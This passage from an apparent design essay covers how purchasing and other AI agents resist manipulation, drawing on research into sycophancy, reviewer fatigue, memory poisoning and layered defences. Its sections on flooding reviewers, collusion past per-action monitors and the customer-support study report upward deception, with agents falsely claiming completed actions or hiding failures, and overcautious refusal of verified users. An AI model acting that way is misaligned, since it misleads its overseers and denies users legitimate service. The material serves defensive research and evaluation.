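These rules help most against counterparts that give orders, but the dishonest supplier doesn't give any, and its intentions aren't clear until it cheats. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks on agents increasingly resemble social engineering (winning people's trust to deceive them) more than simple attempts to override instructions. An agent facing such attacks needs measurable triggers for escalation as well as general advice to be suspicious.

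Anthropic also trains its models to pause when a situation is ambiguous. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that Claude checks in with users about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. However, recognising a patient manipulator is much harder for a model than recognising a complex task.

### Tired reviewers

An alert prevents harm only if the reviewer recognises the problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions. Once in each session, the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

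If reviewers did as badly in the earlier example, they would catch the problem in about two of the 16 correct alerts. That would save about 220, but the reviews would still cost 570. Real reviewers would probably do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and nothing marked the dangerous command as suspicious. Anthropic was also testing its own product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands.

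*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller change in real work. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later part, and the reviewers wrote fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so a general increase in leniency doesn't explain the result. But the agents may have improved, in which case some of the extra approvals were justified.

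More reviews can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated all of an agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it escalated only the riskiest 64%, the share that got through fell to 42%. The fatigue curve is an assumption, so the best escalation rate for real reviewers could be quite different.

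A second automated check can reduce the reviewer's load. Suppose it forwards 80% of the correct alerts in the earlier example and 10% of the false ones. The reviewer then sees about 23 alerts instead of 114, and more than half are correct, but the system catches about 13 manipulative interactions instead of 16. The benefit will be smaller if both checks tend to make the same mistakes.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and moving people between tasks. It also recommends that reviewers not benefit from approving what they review. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on closing a deal shouldn't decide whether the supplier is manipulating the agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that people who oversee automated systems may gradually lose the skills to judge them.

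### Flooding and delay

A counterpart can also tire the reviewer on purpose. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews, and the tired reviewer then approves the malicious action about 40% of the time. If the system escalates only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts to tire.

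A designer can limit flooding by combining all alerts about one supplier into a single case. The supplier can then take up only a small share of the reviewer's attention, however many suspicious messages it sends. This won't help if the supplier can open many accounts, so the company should also verify who is behind each one.

Slow reviews also give counterparts a way to exploit the agent. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers' median response time rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, and they think longer queues may explain this better than more careful reading. At that pace, a 12-hour offer would expire before more than half of the responses arrived. If the agent accepts whenever time runs out, a supplier can avoid review by setting short deadlines. If it refuses instead, the company will lose some genuine bargains, and a hostile counterpart can hold up its purchases by triggering reviews.

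The cost of a review should therefore include the cost of waiting. In the earlier example, if each alert causes a delay that costs 10, the total cost rises from 570 to 1,710. Even if every catch saves 100, the reviews then cost more than the 1,600 they save.

### What an alert should contain

A manipulated agent cannot be relied on to report the manipulation. For example, if it has learned to trust a dishonest supplier, it will describe that supplier as reliable. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) studies a further problem, in which agents hide failures, such as an unsuccessful download, when they report to their users. Designers also cannot assume that an agent will admit it gave in to pressure, so *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) asks agents after each conversation whether pressure changed their answers.

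A monitor outside the agent should write the alert, using original messages, orders and delivery records instead of the agent's summary or stored notes. The alert should begin with the pending action and its consequences, such as paying €50,000 before anyone has counted the goods. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of the 290 reports it examined to approval requests that told users too little, for example by showing a command without its effects on their files.

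The reviewer also needs to see how the agent's treatment of the supplier has changed over time, because the latest order may look normal by itself. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve individual actions. This difference is consistent with people judging more carefully when they can see the whole course of action, although plans may also be wrong more often.

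The alert should include the evidence for manipulation and any innocent explanation, such as a rise in steel prices. It should also show how often similar alerts have been right, because a reviewer who knows that only one in seven is correct is less likely to accuse an honest supplier. The alert should include the deadline for a reply and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

### What the agent does while it waits

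While it waits for a human to respond, the agent should hold back the disputed action and continue with unrelated work. If it must keep buying from the same supplier, it can use terms that experience can't change, such as small orders, a full count of every delivery and no payment in advance. These terms should stay in force if nobody answers by the deadline. The agent should also stop updating what it has learned about the supplier, or the supplier could continue to influence what the agent learns during the review.

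The agent can tell the supplier that the order needs approval without explaining why. This avoids accusing an honest supplier and doesn't reveal what triggered the escalation.

In Claude Code's automatic mode, when a check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval. This lets useful work continue, but a manipulated agent might find another way to give the manipulator what they want. The designer should therefore restrict the outcome as well as the action. For example, an agent that may not pay a supplier in advance should not be able to make the same advance payment in smaller amounts.

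If the reviewer finds manipulation and cancels the order, the agent will still trust the supplier. The designer should therefore be able to restore the agent's notes and settings for that supplier to an earlier date. The last time the cumulative sum was zero is a rough estimate of when the change began, which helps in choosing that date.

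## Measuring what resistance costs in ordinary helpfulness

A purchasing agent that never gives way can't be talked into overpaying, but it also won't listen when a supplier points out that it has ordered the wrong part. An evaluator who counts only how often an agent yields will miss this problem. For example, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to give the same answer whether or not the user mentions a preferred one. The tests measured how often the model adopted wrong suggestions and how accurate it was when users suggested nothing. A model that ignored every suggestion, including correct ones, could pass both tests.

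### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates good judgement from mere reluctance. Let H be the share of cases in which the agent yields to someone who is right, and F the share in which it yields to someone who is wrong. Then

sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. An agent that yields to 84% of people who are right and 16% of people who are wrong therefore has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0. If it yields equally often to both groups, its d' is 0, whether it yields 5% or 95% of the time. A positive c means the agent is reluctant to yield, and a negative c means it yields easily.

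The theory assumes that the agent yields when its confidence in the other party passes a threshold. Raising the threshold changes c and makes the agent yield less often to everyone. The agent raises d' only by getting better at telling the two groups apart.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, provide the rates for a worked example. A simulated user told OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna up to five times that a different answer to a question was correct. The researchers then repeated the test with the model instructed to treat insistence as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change.

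| | Yields to wrong users (F) | Yields to right users (H) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 24.7% | 82.6% | 1.62 | −0.13 |
| Revise only on evidence | 6.7% | 51.7% | 1.54 | 0.73 |

In the first row, z(0.826) is 0.94 and z(0.247) is −0.68, so d' is 1.62. The paper gives 1.61 and 1.52 for the two rows because it adjusts the rates slightly to handle values of 0% and 100%. With the instruction, the model yielded to wrong users almost three quarters less often, but it became no better at distinguishing them from users who were right.

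Whether the instruction is worthwhile depends on how often objectors are right. If a share p of them are right, the instruction causes 0.309p more rejected corrections and prevents 0.180(1 − p) wrong concessions per objector. It therefore reduces the total number of mistakes only if p is below 37%. If a wrong concession is five times as bad as a rejected correction, the limit rises to 74%.

### Seven models under the same pressure

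Basta and colleagues tested GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. They asked each model roughly 1,860 questions on subjects such as law, health and mathematics, four times each. For each model, they kept up to 150 questions that it always got right and 150 to which it always gave the same wrong answer. A simulated user then argued for a wrong answer to the first group and the right answer to the second.

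The user applied the same kinds of pressure in both cases: plain disagreement, claimed expertise, repetition or a textbook citation. The user gave no reasons, and the model couldn't look up the textbook. Every kind of pressure changed more answers than a control condition in which the user only asked the model to double-check.

The GPT-6 models yielded to wrong users at most 25% of the time, with a d' between 1.5 and 1.8. The Ministral models yielded to wrong users 53% to 81% of the time and DeepSeek 55% to 97%, and d' stayed below 0.9 for both. Llama yielded at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong, which is too close to 100% to estimate d' reliably. Llama would have ranked first if the only measure were how often a model accepted valid corrections. The GPT-6 models accepted as few as 40% of valid corrections when the user simply disagreed.

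Citations had more effect than forceful wording. Compared with plain disagreement, citations made five of the seven models more likely to yield, and four of them worse at telling right users from wrong ones. DeepSeek yielded to 97% of wrong users who cited an invented textbook and 93% of right users who cited a real one. Forceful wording made only one model, the largest Ministral, yield more, and it made both GPT-6 models yield less.

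The two groups contain different questions, and the questions a model consistently gets wrong may be harder for it to re-examine. The d' values therefore describe performance on these questions rather than a general ability to recognise honest people. They also do not measure resistance to manipulation in the strict sense, because the user keeps to one claim.

When users claimed expertise, instructing Llama to revise only on evidence cut its rate of yielding to wrong users from 0.97 to 0.11, but also cut its acceptance of valid corrections from 0.99 to 0.38. Its d' rose to 0.93, but a one-line warning not to simply agree with the user alone gave 0.98. The longer instruction clearly beat the warning only when users gave citations. On the smallest Ministral, the longer instruction barely changed how often the model yielded.

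Telling models not to be sycophantic (not to agree just to please the user) can also backfire. *SWAY* (2026) reports that this instruction made Llama agree more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with users more than they did without it.

### Yielding on answers and breaking rules

In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same models act as customer-support agents. An agent could change an account's email address only if a system message said the user had passed verification. Simulated users pressed for the change whether or not they had passed.

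Five models never made the change without valid verification, in 960 conversations each, and they acted on at least 98% of verified requests. These five included Llama and DeepSeek, which had readily abandoned right answers in the first study, so abandoning right answers did not predict breaking policy. The smallest Ministral broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and the user had claimed authority in 45 of those.

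The middle-sized Ministral shows why an evaluator also needs legitimate cases. It broke the rule in only 12 of 960 conversations, which looks fairly safe, but it also refused half of the verified users. In 20% of verified conversations, it told the user it had made the change when it hadn't.

The support agents had an explicit rule and a trustworthy message that settled each case, whereas the models in the first study had only the user's word and their own knowledge. The comparison doesn't show whether the rule or the message mattered more. All the support conversations also followed one template. A purchasing agent deciding whether a supplier's costs have really risen is in a situation more like the first study's.

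### What checkable evidence adds

Verifiable evidence may raise the agent's sensitivity (d') even if its judgement doesn't improve. Suppose the purchasing agent accepts a price rise only after the steel producer confirms the supplier's higher costs. If 90% of honest suppliers can get this confirmation and 10% of dishonest ones can fake it, the agent's d' is z(0.9) − z(0.1), or about 2.6. That is well above what the GPT-6 models achieved under pressure.

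This works only if the agent checks the evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added claims supporting wrong answers to exam questions and varied the source. Four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. They were especially likely to follow results from a lookup tool, but most were nearly as likely to follow a user who only reported that the tool had given that answer. The software around the model should therefore fetch the evidence itself or check where it came from.

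Models can also undervalue good evidence because of who presents it. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models notes that supported the right answer. When the notes appeared as reference material, Qwen3-8B corrected 54% of its wrong answers on average. When the user presented the same notes as a personal opinion, it corrected 40%. The other three models also made fewer corrections when the notes came from the user.

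### Training for better judgement

Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less likely to accept valid corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when users pushed back. On a fact-checking task, the trained model yielded 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when given a reference note.

Shapira and colleagues found a possible reason inside two open models. In each model, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to yielding to users. The models then also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works, although their general abilities hardly changed. Yielding to users and learning from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights.

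Training models both to resist and to accept persuasion can do better. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. They scored each reply by the number of right answers in it and in the turns that followed. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of examples of resisting and accepting persuasion. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The d' values are approximate because they count every error as a wrong decision about whether to yield.

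| Training | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a right correction | Approximate d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 59% | −0.4 |
| Accepting only | 28% | 57% | −0.4 |
| Resisting only | 55% | 19% | −0.7 |
| Both | 62% | 60% | 0.6 |

Training to resist left the model worse at telling good corrections from bad ones, but an evaluator who looked only at the first column would conclude that it had worked. Balanced training improved both rates, including on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The trained model chose between the two answers mainly by comparing the probabilities it assigned them. This works for trivia, where the model often has some relevant knowledge, but it would help much less with a fact that only the supplier knows.

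Balanced training, which teaches a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence, doesn't always improve both behaviours. When Ma and colleagues trained four models this way, both improved in only 9 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B, which had yielded least before the training, improved in both on only one of the four datasets.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the same two measures to a model's decision about whether to act. For example, they asked whether to use a humidifier in a room that was either very dry or dangerously wet, with a fixed rule determining the right answer. Adjusting a model's internal activations made it more likely to act without significantly changing its sensitivity. Training it on the right answers raised its sensitivity but also shifted its bias. If the same holds for yielding to counterparts, a designer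 who wants better judgement needs training cases with known right answers, and should measure bias again after training.

Giving models more room to reason may help without any training. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. With at most 96 tokens (word fragments), Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% but also abandoned more of its right answers, 13.6%. Overall, its d', which measures how well it distinguished wrong answers from right ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. The models were small and the questions multiple-choice, so larger agents may gain less.

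### When the pressure comes from another agent

The simulated users in Basta and colleagues' study followed a script for at most five turns, but another agent can adapt its arguments and continue for longer. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a mistaken user and adapted each argument to the last reply. On questions with a false premise, GPT-5.6 Terra had endorsed the premise, or failed to correct it at the outset, in 25% of conversations by the fifth turn and 65% by the twenty-fifth. The user was always wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how many valid corrections the model would have accepted over the same number of turns.

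Several agents can also mislead a model by agreeing with one another. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 63% of their right answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, but corrected only 52% of their mistakes when all six were right. Asking the models to reflect before settling on an answer made them less likely to change it, whether it was right or wrong.

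Manipulation can be harder to detect in a relationship that lasts many sessions, because a manipulator has time to build up a good record. Suppose an honest supplier and a dishonest one have each delivered 22 full orders, and both now ask the agent to stop counting deliveries. The agent cannot tell them apart from their records (d' = 0), however good its judgement, and a stricter policy can only make it refuse both more often. To distinguish them, it needs new evidence, such as a surprise count of the next delivery.

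Agents can also check too much. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven models on 324 tasks with unreliable partners. Each task involved three decisions about whether to rely on a partner, check its work or help it. GPT-5.6 Sol made all three decisions correctly in 314 tasks. In 32 tasks where an early check cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 paid for one 29 times. The partners followed known rules and weren't trying to exploit the model, so the results show the losses from needless caution but not how well the same models would handle a shaper.

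### A two-sided test

An evaluator can measure both the benefit and the cost of a defence as follows:

1. **Write matched cases.** The counterpart should use the same words in both cases of a pair but be right in only one. Some pairs should involve long relationships, with a shaper that behaves well before it cheats and an honest partner with the same early record. Some cases should combine pressure with real evidence, as in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026). Several wordings are necessary, because *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) found that different wordings moved one model's rate of yielding from 22 points below that for a standard script to 8 points above it.
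2. **Include a control without pressure.** The counterpart should only ask the agent to check again. In the debates between agents that *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examines, 37% of answers changed on self-reflection alone.
3. **Run every case with and without the defence.** The evaluator should score the agent's actions as well as its answers. The legitimate cases should include games where the agent ought to let itself be shaped, true memories that a filter might block, and honest requests that a review might delay.
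4. **Report F and H along with d' and c.** If both rates fall, the defence has probably just made the agent more reluctant. If F rises while H falls, the agent has lost sensitivity, as *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) explains. Small tests can't detect small changes. With about 150 cases on each side, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Luna's d' of 1.61 ran from 1.30 to 1.99.
5. **Weight the two rates by how often each case occurs in real use.** Suppose 980 of every 1,000 counterparts who object are right and 20 are wrong. At the rates in the GPT-6 Luna example, the instruction would prevent about 4 wrong concessions and cause about 300 more rejected corrections. It would be worth using only if a wrong concession cost at least 84 times as much as a rejected correction.

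## Choosing defences that work together

A designer will usually want several defences, but two that work well separately can interfere with each other. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) explains that defences in trained models can conflict when a later one repairs a weakness that an earlier one relies on. *Amulet* (2025) adds that a defence against one risk can make another worse. For example, training a model to withstand deliberately misleading inputs can weaken its privacy. Adaptive agents create further conflicts between defences, and a designer can resolve many of them by deciding who can see which information.

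### Publishing the rule and hiding the numbers

A commitment to ignore threats works only if suppliers can see it, which conflicts with concealing how the agent decides. The designer can use both defences by publishing the rule on threats and hiding the agent's valuations and settings. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that a simple automatic mechanism can be easy for outsiders to understand even if the rest of the agent is not. A company could therefore publish how its payment software treats threats but keep its highest acceptable price secret, because suppliers would ask for that price if they knew it.

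The agent's patience is also worth hiding. In the simulated supply chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the level of patience set in an agent's prompt accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the two sides divided the gains. A supplier may work out this setting over many deals, so hiding it mostly delays discovery.

Publicity and secrecy work together in inspections. Suppose the company announces that it counts one in five deliveries, chosen at random, and that a supplier caught sending too little must make up the shortage and pay a penalty. A supplier that could keep €500 by sending a short order expects to gain 0.8 × €500 = €400 and to lose a fifth of the penalty, so cheating doesn't pay if the penalty is above €2,000. For this to deter cheating, the supplier must know the odds and the penalty but must not know which deliveries the company will count.

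Randomness can also slow monitoring. Suppose the agent hides its settings by adding random variation to its offers, and this variation is as large as the ordinary variation between deals. A supplier whose concessions were 1 standard deviation above normal would now be only 0.71 of the new, larger standard deviation above normal. The cumulative-sum alarm described earlier would take about 19 deals to detect this supplier, instead of about 10. The monitor can avoid the delay by reading the agent's random draws and subtracting them.

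### Freezing, forgetting and keeping records

A frozen agent gets no benefit from a non-manipulable learning rule, because the rule governs updates that the agent never makes. The rule helps only if something else still adapts, such as software that chooses between several frozen policies.

Deleting the agent's memory removes one way to shape its behaviour, but it can also destroy the record that a monitor needs to notice slow drift. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a cluster of slightly biased memories can change an agent's behaviour long before any single entry looks suspicious. The designer should therefore keep a log of orders, prices, inspection results and every note the agent writes or deletes, which monitors can read but the agent can't. The monitor should calculate its alarms from the numbers in this log, because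 suppliers' messages can mislead a monitor as well as the agent.

The log also makes repairs easier. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment with an agent that built new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all of it. A designer can remove derived notes only if the log shows which notes came from which.

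### Leaving room for human judgement

Escalation can undermine a commitment to ignore threats. Suppose the agent never pays after a threat, but passes a share e of threats to a manager, who gives in to a share y of those. A threat then succeeds with probability ey, which must stay below 1/6 in the earlier example of the delayed shipment. If the manager sees half of all threats, giving in to just under a third of them is safe. But suppliers will learn which wording gets a threat to the manager, and once every threat gets through, the safe share falls to just under a sixth.

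The commitment should therefore bind the manager too. The manager can cancel the order, buy elsewhere or accept evidence that costs have really risen, but can't approve extra money in response to a threat. Changing the policy for future disputes should require two people and a waiting period. The commitment will lose the company money in the rare cases where paying would have been best, and it is unsuitable where a refusal could seriously harm outsiders.

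Suppliers can still try to influence whether the manager treats a demand as a threat or an honest warning. The manager should base that decision on invoices and market prices, without negotiating with the supplier's agent.

### A purchasing agent with twenty suppliers

Consider a purchasing agent that buys parts every week from twenty suppliers. Each supplier has its own agent, and some of these run on stronger models than the buyer's. The company places 1,040 orders a year, or 52 with each supplier. A reasonable design might look like this:

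| Channel | Choice | Main cost | Test result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Freeze them, and replace the model only after new tests | Slow response to market changes | A newly trained exploiter earns more than its best fixed strategy |
| Context | Clear it after each order, and admit only quotes and checked claims | Some useful remarks never reach the agent | An unsupported remark changes the price the agent accepts |
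| Memory | Keep prices and delivery records for each supplier, but no judgements about trust | Good suppliers never earn lighter checks | The agent relaxes its terms after 22 honest deliveries |
| Terms and threats | Publish the inspection odds, the penalties and the rule on threats | About 208 counts a year, and some losses from refusing to pay | The exploiter earns more by threatening or sending short orders |
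| Human review | Escalate drift alarms, changed bank details and unusually large orders | Staff time and delayed orders | A planted slow drift raises no alarm, or the reviewer approves a planted fraud |

The designer freezes the weights because a safe learning rule would take too long to work. A low-swap-regret rule choosing between three negotiating policies needs roughly a thousand orders to bring average swap regret down to 0.1, which would take 19 years with one supplier. Pooling all twenty suppliers shortens this to about a year, but the guarantee then covers only the total loss across suppliers. It allows a total loss of 104 a year, and the loss on one order is at most 1, so one supplier could exploit all 52 of its yearly orders without the total exceeding that limit. Suppliers can also search for flaws in a frozen policy, so the company should keep testing the agent after release.

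The context needs strict limits because a stronger model may win arguments it shouldn't. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Market Signal Injection* that even one sentence can do damage. In their simulated markets, language models set prices for two competing firms. They told one firm's agent that the market was stagnating, although the agent already had the figures that determined demand. The table shows the two firms' average score on a profit index, where 0 is ordinary competition and 1 is monopoly.

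| | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Attack, no defence | −1.88 | −0.41 |
| Attack, commentary removed | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Attack, limits on the agent's prices | −1.60 | −1.09 |

Removing the commentary worked much better than limiting the agent's prices. The price limits left the Haiku market worse off than having no defence. Lee and Park tested the two defences only separately. They warn that commentary can contain useful information, so the purchasing company's software should check claims, such as a report that a factory has closed, and pass on those that are true.

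The choice for memory addresses a problem that can arise even when nobody is shaping the agent. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, buying from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. The suppliers followed fixed bargaining rules. For 17 of the models, fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of completed negotiations late in the year than early on. On repeat orders from honest suppliers, 16 models were no better at keeping a good price than if their agreed prices had been put in random order.

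Better records might have helped, because the shops in the simulation pooled stock of the same product from different suppliers, so a high return rate never showed which supplier had sent the defective goods. The purchasing company should label each delivery with its supplier and show the agent the best price that supplier has accepted before. It should also verify who owns each supplier account, because *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a single language model running many seller identities, with differently worded listings for equally fraudulent goods.

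Human review should take little time if the alarms are well chosen. With the settings used earlier, a cumulative-sum alarm raises about one false alarm in 930 orders, or roughly one a year across all twenty suppliers. Each further measure the company monitors this way adds about one more false alarm a year.

The company should judge the design by its total purchasing results as well as its losses to fraud. In the simulation by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most careful buyer, with 0.12% of its spending going to fraudulent suppliers, but it finished eighth in final assets. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first, with more than five times Opus's assets, although 18.5% of its spending went to fraudulent suppliers. The models differed in many other ways, so this doesn't show that caution held Opus back.

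### A one-off sale

Now suppose the agent is selling a single used machine to a buyer it will never meet again. The buyer can't profit in a later deal from what the agent has learned, so the designer can drop persistent memory, the drift alarm and the learning rule. Secrecy becomes more useful, because the buyer can't work out the agent's lowest acceptable price from a series of deals.

The agent could ask for sealed bids by a deadline and accept the best one above its minimum. Holding out for a fair share makes less sense here, since this buyer won't return and behave better. Sealed bids also prevent long haggling. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, agents took an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21% to 34% of the possible gains to the delay. But with sealed bids, the two sides can't discuss changes that would benefit both, such as a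 later delivery date.

With only one contract to check, the owner can afford to review it before the agent signs.

However, the sale may be a one-off for the owner but not for the selling agent. If thousands of owners use the same agent, a buyer's agent can practise on all of them, and a published policy on threats becomes useful again. The evaluator should therefore let an exploiter deal with many fresh copies of the agent. The design is failing if the exploiter pays less as it gains practice.

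### A personal assistant with a long memory

A personal assistant that has worked for someone for years needs a very different memory policy. It should keep its notes, because they are much of what makes it useful and because most of the influence on it comes from the user, who is entitled to change its behaviour. Only the user, however, should be able to set a standing preference. The assistant can use information from emails, websites and shops' agents in its answers, but should not treat it as authorization for a payment. Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which stored notes sometimes expressed a claim more confidently than the user had, so the assistant should also keep the user's own words.

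Logs are harder to justify here because they record someone's private life. Restoring an old copy of the memory can also bring back something the user asked to erase. The designer can keep a list of deletions and reapply it after every restoration. The designer can also limit the monitor's log to summary figures, such as each shop's share of purchases. The log would show that one shop's share had grown from 10% to 60%, but not which message started the change.

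A published commitment offers less protection, because outsiders are unlikely to have read it and the user would suffer the consequences of a refusal. The assistant should tell the user about any threat and let the user decide. Otherwise, it should ask only about payments, private information and lasting changes to its behaviour, to avoid burdening the user with questions.

An evaluator can test the design by having an exploiter run a shop that deals fairly for several simulated months and then raises its prices. The design fails if the assistant keeps buying there longer than a copy without notes from those months would. It also fails if the defences make the assistant forget or doubt preferences the user really stated.

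### Testing the complete design

The effect of combining defences isn't the sum of their separate effects, so the evaluator has to train a new exploiter against the complete design. The closest published test of layered defences in a multi-agent setting is *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026). A team of agents, all using the same model, ran a simulated nuclear power plant while an attacker sent them messages over up to ten turns. The researchers added a safety advisor (another agent that reviews decisions), a set of guardrails (such as requiring two agents to approve major actions), or both. The table shows how often the attacker made the plant lose a critical safety function in runs that began in normal operation.

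| Defences | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.4% | 38.2% |
| Advisor | 18.1% | 33.3% |
| Guardrails | 20.8% | 33.3% |
| Both | 1.4% | 43.1% |

If each defence had cut successful attacks by the same proportion with or without the other, the combination would have left 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 29% for Claude Haiku. The combination did far better than that for GPT-5.4-mini, but worse than no defence for Claude Haiku. The Haiku advisor often approved requests from attackers posing as people in authority, while the GPT advisor vetoed them.

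Each figure comes from 72 sessions with one random seed, so the exact sizes are uncertain. But when the plant started with an accident, attacks on GPT-5.4-mini succeeded more often with both defences (29.2%) than with neither (23.6%). The researchers did not train an attacker against each combination of defences. Doing so might have revealed further weaknesses.

Few other studies of this kind exist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in systems with several language-model agents, found 44 works mainly about evaluation. Of these, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of the 42 also tested a defence. Nobody appears to have trained a shaper against an agent that combines limits on learning, memory controls, commitments and human review.

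Research on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its rules) is somewhat encouraging. Luo (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences against 19 attacks and found that well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss of usefulness. But each attack lasted only one turn, so a manipulator had no time to build trust. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) examined a stack of seven safeguards and found that four of them left the model's response to nearly every adversarial prompt unchanged, which shows that a stack can contain layers that do almost nothing.

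To find such layers, the evaluator can remove one defence at a time and train a new exploiter against each reduced design. Six defences require seven exploiters, including one for the complete design, whereas testing every combination would require 64. Each of Piche and colleagues' experiments took 56 hours. At that rate, training seven exploiters would take about 16 days on one graphics processor. If removing a defence changes nothing, another may be providing the same protection, so the evaluator should also try removing both before discarding either.

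In some of these tests, the exploiter should control several suppliers. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that a monitor checking each action reduced the success rate of a single compromised coding agent from 72% to 12%. Two colluding agents still succeeded 30% of the time, because each agent's actions could look harmless separately. Two suppliers could similarly take turns offering the agent bad terms, with neither deviating enough to trigger an alarm. The monitor should therefore also track the total deviation across all suppliers.

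Attackers can optimize an attack against a finished design. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) first chose mediation as the best way to keep language-model agents cooperating in a simulated market, then repeatedly improved the attackers' prompts to defeat it. The strongest attack reduced the agents' total payoff by 13.3%, and the market recovered after each disruption.

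The evaluator should also run the complete design on ordinary work. Bhowmik's combination of four memory defences used 4.5% more tokens, the sum of their separate increases, with no detectable loss of accuracy. But in the first attempt, wrapping the defences around one another cut one of them off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. That fault caused a crash, but a defence that failed silently could appear to have found nothing suspicious. Each test should therefore include a few planted problems that every defence should catch.

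Finally, the test should continue after the alarm goes off. *SoK* notes that stopping an attack doesn't undo its effects on memory or on permissions the agent has already passed on. The evaluator should restore the agent's notes, let the same exploiter return under a new name, and check whether the exploiter still gets better terms than it would from an agent it had never met.
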